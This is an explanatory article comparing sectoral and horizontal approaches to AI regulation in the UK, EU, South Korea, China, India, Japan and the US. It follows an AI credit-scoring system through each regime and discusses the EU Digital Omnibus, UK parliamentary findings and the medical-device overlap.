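# Should AI be governed by sectoral regulators or by one horizontal AI law?

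## What is the difference between sectoral and horizontal AI regulation?

Under sectoral regulation, the bodies that already oversee a field such as banking or medicine also oversee AI in that field, under that field's laws. A horizontal AI law is one statute that sets rules for AI across all or most sectors. The United Kingdom, India, Japan and the United States rely mainly on existing regulators. The European Union (EU) and South Korea have each passed a horizontal law with binding duties.

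Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. The system calculates a score from an applicant's income and payment history, and the bank bases its lending decision largely on that score. Credit scoring with AI is part of the daily business of Swiss banks, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. When the Swiss financial regulator FINMA surveyed about 400 institutions, roughly half were already using AI of some kind.

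Sectoral regulation treats an AI credit scorer primarily as a way of lending money, so the financial regulator applies the same lending rules to it as to a loan officer with a spreadsheet. A horizontal law treats it as an AI system and puts it in the same legal category as software that marks exams or sorts CVs, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview also gives as examples. A financial regulator knows what a bad loan decision looks like, but a horizontal law can reach uses that no existing regulator watches closely.

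### Three choices inside one debate

A government choosing between sectoral and horizontal AI regulation has to decide which sectors its rules cover, who enforces them, and whether they are legally binding. It can make each decision separately, though people often argue as if there were only one choice. Most governments end up with a mixture.

Horizontal laws are named for their broad coverage, but even the EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't cover all AI. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems that exist only for scientific research. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to AI in some products with their own safety regimes, such as cars and aircraft. The rules also vary in strictness. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on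 a limited group of high-risk uses, requires some other systems to be transparent, and leaves most AI alone.

The EU's AI Act is a single law, but it relies heavily on sector authorities for enforcement. Under the July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national financial supervisor enforces the Act's high-risk rules for banks if the AI system is directly connected with their financial services. For AI in regulated products, the authority that already oversees the product enforces the rules. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, cover sensitive uses such as policing and border control. Member states may depart from the arrangements for banks and products if they keep the authorities coordinated. While the Act was still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, warned that these enforcers might interpret the same requirement differently.

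The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to rely slightly more on sectoral law. It lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for certain products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Whether the rules are binding is the choice people overlook most often. Both sectoral and horizontal regulation can be either binding or soft, though many people assume that sectoral regulation is soft and horizontal law is binding. Soft law means principles, guidance and voluntary codes that carry no legal penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 covers the whole economy, but its duties fall mostly on the government, and it contains no penalties for companies. The UK has no general AI statute, but its regulators can still fine a bank whose loan scoring breaks lending or data protection rules. The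 UK's soft law is the set of AI principles it has added on top of those binding rules.

### One loan application in three systems

The UK has no law specifically for the bank's scorer. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lending, requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can afford the loan, whatever tool they use. Data protection law governs the applicant's personal data, and the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination. The bank does not need outside approval before it uses the scorer, but the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, expects larger banks to validate their models using staff who did not build them. A rejected applicant who thinks the decision was unfair complains to the bank first. If the bank rejects the complaint or does not answer within eight weeks, the applicant can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which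 can order the bank to provide a remedy.

The EU's AI Act covers this case explicitly. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Listed systems are normally classed as high-risk and must meet the Act's main safety and rights requirements. Systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt from this category. A loan scorer is unlikely to qualify, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

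The "credit scoring" category is narrower than the phrase suggests. In its worked examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* treats as in scope a score that a credit agency passes to someone else for a decision on a mortgage or housing. It excludes software that only values the mortgaged house, software that only tracks the loan after the bank has granted it, and most tools for handling complaints about a refusal.

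The Act then places duties on the developer that builds the system (the Act's term is "provider") and the deployer that uses it in its own work. The developer of a scorer must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it and make sure it keeps logs. The bank that uses the scorer is the deployer. If the bank also builds the scorer and puts it into service under its own name, it is a provider too and has both sets of duties.

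The developer of a credit-scoring system does most of the checking before the system is used. Under the "internal control" procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, the developer assesses its own system with no outside certifier. A substantial change to the system requires a fresh assessment, under the European Commission's *Article 43*. *Article 27* requires deployers of credit-scoring systems, such as banks, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using them. Deployers should then notify the supervising authority, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. That authority, normally the financial supervisor, can demand the documentation and training data, and can see the source code if those prove insufficient.

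*Article 86* of the Act gives a rejected applicant the right to a clear explanation from the bank of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it. Other EU law increasingly does so for consumer loans. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask for an explanation and a human review of an automated assessment.

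The applicant can also complain to the supervisor. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires the supervisor to take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but does not require it to rule on the applicant's loan. The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that existing remedies under EU and national law remain available, and these are likely to matter more to an individual who wants the decision changed.

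Most of these rules also do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone systems such as credit scorers to 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. At the end of 2026, a bank in Paris that scores applicants is therefore subject mainly to financial and data protection law, much as a bank in London is.

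South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It lists loan screening as an example of high-impact AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. Companies that develop such AI, or offer products and services that use it, must carry out a risk management plan, arrange human oversight, keep records, and be able to explain the main criteria behind a result as far as the technology allows. A bank that only buys a scoring tool for its own staff could therefore argue that it is a user of AI and has fewer duties.

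Before launch, the Korean operator decides whether its system is high-impact and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm this. The Act encourages but does not require an assessment of the system's effect on people's rights. The ministry can investigate after a complaint. But financial law is again more useful for the applicant's own dispute. The Credit Information Act gives people a right to an explanation of an automated credit evaluation and a way to contest it, and the Financial Supervisory Service mediates disputes with banks.

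None of the three systems requires an outsider to approve the credit-scoring model before a lender starts using it to reject applicants. A British or EU bank that also uses the model to calculate its capital needs its supervisor's permission, but that check protects the bank's solvency, not the applicant. The horizontal laws add duties specific to AI, but they add much less to the applicant's means of redress, which come largely from older law in all three places.

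### Hub and spoke

Sector regulators such as banking supervisors, medicines agencies and transport authorities all need staff who understand machine learning, and few can hire enough. One answer is the "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central body (the hub) supplies expertise, testing methods and common guidance, while the sector regulators (the spokes) keep their legal powers.

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, held a consultation on how to make AI systems accountable. Google proposed in its comment that a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology should inform the sector regulators, which it preferred to creating a new "Department of AI". The NTIA received more than 1,400 comments, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*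 (2024), and the NTIA's report called for independent evaluations of AI systems and for consequences when those systems create new risks.

In the loan scorer example, the financial supervisor would still inspect the bank under a hub model, perhaps using a bias test that the hub had designed and that health and employment regulators also used. Sharing a test costs less than having each agency develop its own. But a hub without legal powers cannot help where no regulator has jurisdiction, or make a reluctant regulator act. A hub can also operate under a horizontal law. In the EU, for example, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, helps coordinate joint investigations by national authorities.

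### China's separate rules and shared registry

China fits neither design neatly. The Carnegie Endowment describes China's approach as "vertical", meaning that each application or type of AI has a separate regulation. Many writers use "vertical" and "sectoral" as synonyms, which is confusing here because China's binding rules for particular techniques apply across industries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the writing of those rules.

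China's regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it covers the spread of information online, price discrimination, and the workloads that algorithms set for delivery drivers. Rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as deepfakes) followed in January 2023 and require consent from people whose face or voice the technology alters. Interim measures for generative AI services came into force in August 2023. The argument for writing these rules separately is that a duty about drivers' workloads would be meaningless for deepfakes.

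China's three regulations share an algorithm registry, which the recommendation rules created and the later rules reused. Developers file information in this central database, such as the sources of their training data and possible security risks. The registry is a horizontal tool within a set of vertical rules. The bank's loan scorer falls largely outside all three regulations, which shows the limit of this approach. A loan applicant in China would rely mainly on the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

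Chinese academics have drafted laws that would bring the country's separate AI rules together. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in August 2023, with a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a permit. Another group of scholars released its own draft in March 2024. Neither text is a government bill. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Lawmakers instead added to the Cybersecurity Law an article on AI, which has been in force since January 2026. As of late 2026, a comprehensive law remains a proposal, though it could still come. The Carnegie Endowment noted that China's internet rules also began with narrow regulations, followed later by a broad statute.

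### Seven jurisdictions compared

The United States is the hardest to classify because its federal and state governments take different approaches. *A question of style* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) describes a piecemeal and largely voluntary federal approach alongside intense and binding state regulation. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What the rules cover | Who enforces them | Do they bind? | Dates |
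|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Each regulator's own field | Existing regulators | Sector laws bind; AI principles are soft law | Principles: March 2023 |
| India | Each regulator's own field, plus national AI guidelines | Existing regulators and ministries | Existing laws bind; AI guidelines are soft law | Guidelines: November 2025 |
| Japan | Whole economy | Existing ministries, with a central AI headquarters to coordinate | Sector laws bind; AI law has no penalties | AI Promotion Act: 2025 |
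| US | Federal rules by field; state laws vary | Federal agencies and state authorities | Federal AI guidance mostly voluntary; state laws bind | No general federal AI law |
| China | Particular types of AI in any sector | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | Yes | March 2022, January 2023, August 2023 |
| EU | Most of the economy; main duties for high-risk systems | National authorities, many of them sectoral, and the AI Office | Yes | In force August 2024; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
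| South Korea | Most of the economy; main duties for high-impact AI | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, with low fines | In force January 2026 |

### Who prefers which design

Preferences between sectoral and horizontal regulation seem to depend partly on people's roles in policymaking. In *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026) expected generalists, who are active in many policy fields, to favour horizontal rules, and specialists, who work mostly in one, to favour sectoral ones. They surveyed more than 190 organisations and individuals in France, Germany and Switzerland who deal with AI policy in banking, health, social welfare or AI itself.

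The answers leaned that way, with public interest groups and trade unions more likely to support encompassing regulation, and occupational associations and public administrations more inclined towards sectoral rules. The evidence is modest. The researchers call it "indicative", and some 190 respondents is a small sample for three countries and four policy fields. The split was sharper when respondents were asked about their own field. Support for inclusion in a broader AI framework was markedly lower in fields with many specialists, especially health. This could reflect expertise, because people in health know what a general rule would miss, or self-interest, because a health agency has powers to lose. A survey of preferences cannot distinguish between these explanations.

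*Policy Integration for Realists* (Trein and Varone, 2026), a September conference paper apparently based on the same survey, reports that a significant share of respondents considered an integrated approach to AI regulation important, but most thought a fully integrated framework would be impossible to enforce in practice. Trein and Varone take this as support for modest, targeted regulation. That is a fair reading of what practitioners expect, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen. Switzerland has chosen not to pass a horizontal AI statute, and the high-risk part of the AI Act does not yet apply in France and Germany, so most of these respondents were judging rules that nobody had yet tried to enforce.

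## Why do some governments leave AI to existing regulators, and does it work?

Governments that leave AI to existing regulators assume that AI's danger depends on how it is used. The same language model can draft a café menu or summarise a patient's notes, but only a mistake in the summary is likely to hurt anyone. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued in the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* that horizontal legislation is too blunt for risks that vary this much and could burden safe and helpful uses. Some people who want tougher rules also accept the premise. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights, wrote in the same collection that an AI act should regulate the uses of AI in fields such as health and education, not the technology itself.

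If what matters is how AI is used, the regulators that already oversee each use are better placed to start, because they have expertise, inspectors, legal powers and existing law to apply. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that a firm's legal responsibilities are the same whether it uses AI or linear regression, a basic statistical technique (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, transcript). Supporters also say that a regulator can rewrite its guidance in months, while a statute can take years to pass and may be out of date by then.

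Critics generally accept that existing law applies to AI, but they doubt that regulators and victims can enforce it against systems whose workings they cannot see, or that it covers the companies that build those systems.

### The UK's five principles

The UK government set out its approach in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

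- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

Ministers expected to follow these soft-law principles with a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them, once Parliament had time.

Ministers also promised central support functions within government. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, assess risks that cut across sectors and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. They would also scan for new risks, support innovators with testbeds, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries' rules. In 2024 the government added £10 million for regulators' AI skills, which Mökander welcomed but thought far too little.

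The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three options with doing nothing. The figures below cover ten years and are in 2019 prices.

| Option | Yearly cost to business | Total cost | Benefits given a money value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing regulators with advisory principles | £18.4m | £203.4m | £35.9m | −£167.6m |
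| 2. Existing regulators with a duty to regard the principles, plus central support (preferred) | £29.7m | £387.0m | £35.9m | −£351.1m |
| 3. Central AI regulator with requirements like the EU's | £834.3m | £7,566.7m | £56.7m | −£7,510.1m |

Officials estimated that a central regulator (option 3) would cost businesses 28 times as much per year as the preferred option (option 2). Much of that gap comes from assumptions. Officials did not measure compliance costs under options 1 and 2, but set them at 10% of the cost per AI business under option 3. They also assumed that 10% of the roughly 432,000 businesses that had adopted AI would act to comply under option 2, compared with 40% under option 3.

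The estimate of benefits is even more limited, because it counts only the extra demand for AI products that would come from greater public trust. It leaves out the value of sparing someone a wrongful arrest or a biased job rejection. On the monetary figures alone, doing nothing was the best choice. The department preferred option 2 because of benefits it had not priced, such as clearer rules and less harm, yet it expected option 3 to benefit consumers most. The assessment is decent evidence that an EU-style law would cost British business more, but it can't show whether the extra protection would be worth the money.

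Parliament never enacted the duty on regulators, so the UK's approach is closer to option 1, with some central support, than to the option its officials recommended.

### Indian finance

India's financial regulators have taken the sectoral approach further than most. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises the country's banks and other lenders, appointed a committee led by the computer scientist Pushpak Bhattacharyya to write a framework for AI in finance. The committee published its report on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI) in August 2025.

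The report has seven principles, which the committee called "sutras". Several resemble the UK's: trust, fairness, accountability, understandable systems, and safety and resilience. Another is to put people first and let humans override AI. The most distinctive is "innovation over restraint", which means regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal.

The committee turned the principles into 26 recommendations. To encourage AI, it proposed shared data and computing infrastructure, a sandbox where firms could test systems, and AI models built for Indian finance. To contain the risks, it wanted every regulated firm to adopt an AI policy approved by its board, keep an inventory of its AI systems, audit them, report incidents and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. It also asked supervisors to be lenient about a first error if the firm had proper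 safeguards, on the reasoning that banks will hide their mistakes if every report brings a penalty. This leniency makes sense for supervisors, but its benefit to customers harmed by a first error is less clear.

The RBI's survey for the report suggests why the committee worried about restraining AI. Of 612 supervised institutions, only 127, or about 21%, were using or developing AI, and the smallest cooperative banks were using none. Most of the systems were fairly simple. Controls were weak even among the adopters, of which about 15% used tools to interpret their models' results. A general AI law would have applied to few Indian lenders in 2025, but those lenders would have needed stronger controls.

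The FREE-AI report's recommendations bind a bank only when the RBI writes them into a direction. Older directions already imposed some relevant requirements. The RBI's 2023 rules on outsourced technology keep a bank responsible for what its suppliers do, and its 2025 rules on digital lending require the lender to record a borrower's age, occupation and income before extending credit.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, adopted binding rules sooner. In February 2025 it passed a short amendment to its regulations that makes the firms it supervises responsible to investors for the output of any AI tool they use, including tools bought from another company. In June 2025 it published draft guidelines on testing, bias, disclosure and model management.

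### London and Singapore

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for failures in their area. It also lets firms test AI systems with its support before a wider launch.

These general rules have to cover a lot of AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of firms were already using AI, and nearly half said they only partly understood the AI they used. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities' "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules and senior managers' responsibilities apply to AI. The committee complained that firms could not tell what existing law required,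 but it did not ask for an AI law.

A sectoral regulator can set specific expectations for AI. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would list their AI systems, rate how much harm each could do, and apply stronger controls to the riskier ones. Such guidelines are not law, but banks have good reason to follow them because MAS licenses banks and considers compliance with its guidelines when it assesses a firm.

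### National policy in India and Japan

India's government applied the same thinking to the whole economy in November 2025. Its AI Governance Guidelines advised against a standalone AI law for now, arguing that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime could handle many of the risks. The guidelines adopted the RBI committee's seven sutras, making principles written for banks national policy within three months. They also proposed a central group to coordinate ministries and regulators.

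In February 2026 India went beyond guidance and amended its rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000 to require labels on AI-generated media and much faster removal of unlawful content. The change took effect within days and needed no new act of parliament. This supports the claim that governments can act faster through existing law, although rules that ministers can write this quickly also get less scrutiny.

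Japan's economy-wide AI Promotion Act has no penalties and relies on companies to cooperate with government measures. It set up a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister, which drew up a national AI plan. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and then offer guidance or advice.

An early test came in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, were making sexualised images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to fix the problem. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows large fines. X restricted the feature that month, but several governments were pressing it at once, so it is unclear how much Japan's request contributed.

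### Same laws, different enforcement in the United States

In April 2023 four US agencies said in a joint statement that their existing powers applied to automated systems just as they did to other practices. They were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," said Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC. More agencies joined a year later.

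The statutes behind the statement remain in force, but federal enforcement has changed. After President Trump took office in January 2025, the employment commission removed its AI guidance from its website. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a seemingly neutral rule unjustifiably harms one group. Most complaints about biased algorithms take that form, because few developers set out to discriminate. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, but it still pursues companies that make false claims about their AI products.

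States can still enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state relied on consumer protection and fair lending law and didn't need an AI statute. Existing law can therefore work much as the agencies said it would, if officials choose to enforce it. A horizontal AI law would have the same weakness, because officials could fail to enforce it too.

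### What the UK Parliament's committee found

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into the UK approach in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, its report published on 14 September 2026, found the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found many regulators and no single body to coordinate them, although the central functions of 2023 were meant to provide coordination.

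Opinion in Parliament had shifted. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had judged the sectoral approach right in its report *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

Much of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' criticism concerns timing. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it says that UK law mostly applies when someone deploys an AI system, and that regulators cannot test or block a system before its release. This claim is too sweeping for some sectors, since higher-risk medical software needs outside certification before it goes on sale. But it fits the regulators that cover the whole economy. At a February hearing, transcribed in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the equality and data protection regulators both confirmed that they have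 no power to approve or refuse a new AI product.

The committee also found that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, which often know less about the risks and have less money to deal with them. Sector regulation tends to produce this result because a financial supervisor, for example, has authority over a bank but usually not over the company that built the bank's model.

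Other gaps appear where each regulator's remit ends. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content, search services and pornography sites, so a chatbot that does none of these things can fall outside it. The government noticed this gap and sought powers to close it, which supporters of the sectoral approach can fairly count as a success. But nobody seems to have looked for such gaps across all regulators, although MPs asked for a full analysis in 2023. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that he had not seen a single review of gaps on AI, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for them.

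Some existing regulators also lack money. AI bias can occur in any sector, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law across Great Britain, but its budget in early 2026 was £17.1 million, the same as in 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called this a 35% cut over ten years and said the commission lacks capacity more than legal powers to deal with discrimination by AI. By contrast, Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

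Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software did not recognise him. Stephenson said the software was worse at recognising Black faces. The Equality Act covered the driver's complaint, but he had no clear way to get the problem fixed except by going to court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's support. Uber Eats settled the claim in 2024. The commission's budget is frozen, so it cannot fund every case like his.

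Some public uses of AI have no sector regulator. The benefits system, for example, has no equivalent of the FCA, which supervises banks. Stephenson cited the tax authority's attempt to find people who had left the country but still claimed child benefit. In 63% of the cases it identified, the people had not left permanently. Some may have returned across the Irish land border, which the travel data would have missed.

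The committee recommends an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including bans on some uses, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and duties on everyone in the supply chain. A single independent regulator would take complaints about AI, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

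The existing regulators were less enthusiastic about this. Stephenson said the government should first fund the bodies it already has, and Ofcom's witness wanted any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. Stephenson has a point, even though regulators have an obvious interest in keeping their remits. More money for existing regulators would have helped the Uber Eats driver at least as much as a new statute. But only legislation could let a regulator stop a dangerous product before release, or shift responsibility to the developer.

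### The government's answer

Ministers have not ruled out legislation. On 23 September 2026, nine days after the committee reported, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee. He said the government was examining how existing institutions and rules "need to respond as the technology develops", and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He thereby conceded that the present rules may need to change, but did not commit the government to any action.

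Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was firmer in a BBC television interview on 6 December, when he defended Britain's reliance on sector-based oversight and called mandatory independent checks before release "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). His main worry was that Britain could pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

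The worry has some basis. British organisations mostly rent their AI from foreign companies, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes, so conditions on release could affect many industries at once. According to Constantin, Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

But Reynolds was answering a narrower question than the one the human rights committee had asked. A foreign developer might withhold a model to avoid a compulsory test. It would have much less reason to do so if Britain only funded its equality regulator properly, or gave a courier a cheaper way to complain than going to court.

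## Why have others passed one AI law, and does it work?

The European Commission considered and rejected leaving AI to sector laws two years before Britain chose that approach. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, compared a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, a sectoral "ad-hoc" approach and several versions of a horizontal law. The Commission chose binding duties for high-risk systems in all sectors, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems.

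Under the sectoral option, the EU would have amended its existing laws one at a time. The Commission listed 19 product laws that might need changes, covering products from toys and lifts to aircraft and railways. Uses of AI that threaten people's rights, rather than their physical safety, were harder to fit into existing laws. Data protection law applies to personal data whatever technology handles it, and the Commission did not want to add AI rules to it. The EU would therefore have needed a new act for each such use, such as screening job applicants or marking exams, unless it could amend an existing law to cover it.

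The Commission also expected inconsistent rules, because each law could define AI differently and a system that fell under several laws could face conflicting duties. A company selling similar software to several industries would have to meet several sets of rules, which would divide the single market by sector. Passing so many laws could also take a very long time.

Parts of this case are weaker than they look. The Commission defined the sectoral option as having no coordination between sectors and no forum for national authorities, then counted both against it. A central hub, like the one UK officials preferred in their impact assessment, might have solved part of the problem. The argument about speed is also weaker now, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the Act's high-risk duties will not start until December 2027 at the earliest. The argument about gaps is stronger,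 because amending sector laws does little for people affected by AI in a field that has no sector law.

### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The product route covers AI in goods already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the relevant law must require an outside body to assess the product. The Digital Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to the regulation's recitals, AI has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient does not count.

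The other route depends on how a system is used. Besides credit scoring, Annex III lists uses in employment, education and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Both routes lead to the requirements that the loan scorer's developer must meet, including those on human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These have to suit both AI in a lift and AI that marks exams, so the Act states them in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Developers therefore depend on harmonised standards, the European technical standards that fill in the detail. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

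### Late standards and new dates

The European standards bodies were due to deliver the standards in 2025 but fell behind. The Omnibus cites the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities and the system for certifying products. The Commission first proposed linking the start date to the arrival of standards and guidance, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

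| AI system | Law that sets the AI requirements | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use, such as credit scoring | AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device | AI Act alongside device law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | AI Act originally, now the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, on 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start.

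The delay also exempts more systems from the high-risk rules. A system already on the market before the rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, though software that changes often may lose the exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

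Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers tools built for that purpose, and other image generators if such results are foreseeable and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, 11 months after the Grok images caused an outcry. This is decent evidence that lawmakers can update a horizontal law within a year of a new harm, at least when they already have an amending bill in front of them.

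### Medical devices and double regulation

The main objection to the Act's product route is that companies must satisfy two laws for one product. Software that looks for tumours in scans already falls under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Its manufacturer has to manage risks, show that the device performs as claimed and monitor it after sale, and usually needs a certificate from an independent body. The AI Act adds its own requirements, such as checking the training data for bias. Laboratory tests that use AI face the same overlap, because a companion regulation already covers them.

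BVMed, the German medical technology association, argues in its position paper *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* that lawmakers should build any AI requirements into device law to avoid duplicate or conflicting duties. The law firm Hogan Lovells makes a similar point in *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, warning that dual compliance would delay products from reaching the market.

To limit the overlap, the Act allows manufacturers to include its checks in the risk and quality systems they already run, and requires the Commission to publish guidance on this by August 2027. The Omnibus exemptions for products with equivalent rules could reduce the overlap further. It is hard to say how much duplication would remain, because no manufacturer has to meet the Act's high-risk rules yet.

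Industry wanted a fuller separation between the AI Act and product law. For products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, the Act applies alongside the product law. It mostly leaves Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, to sector law, which is supposed to absorb the Act's requirements over time. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. Parliament's March 2026 negotiating position on the Omnibus would have moved Section A products in general to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* explains.

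In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, presents such a move as transferring the rules to device law, which would contain specific AI requirements that reflect those in the Act. It concedes that neither regime might clearly apply for a period. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International objects that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk duties, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap.

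The dispute over Annex I delayed the Omnibus, which negotiators had expected to settle in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the deal of 7 May, machinery moved to Section B and medical devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. The regulation's stated reason is the "specific nature of machinery", but most industries could make a similar argument.

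The device industry may still get what it wants, because the reform of device law is not finished. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in September against a "sector exit" for medical devices. On 3 December, Parliament's health committee approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The same day, TÜV-Verband said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept some form of exemption.

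The inspection companies know a lot about unsafe devices, but they also earn money from independent checks. The reform is not yet law because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. For now, AI medical devices fall under both regimes, and the AI Act's high-risk duties are due to apply in August 2028.

### Machinery moves to its own law

The Commission now has to write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the relevant ones written for the AI Act.

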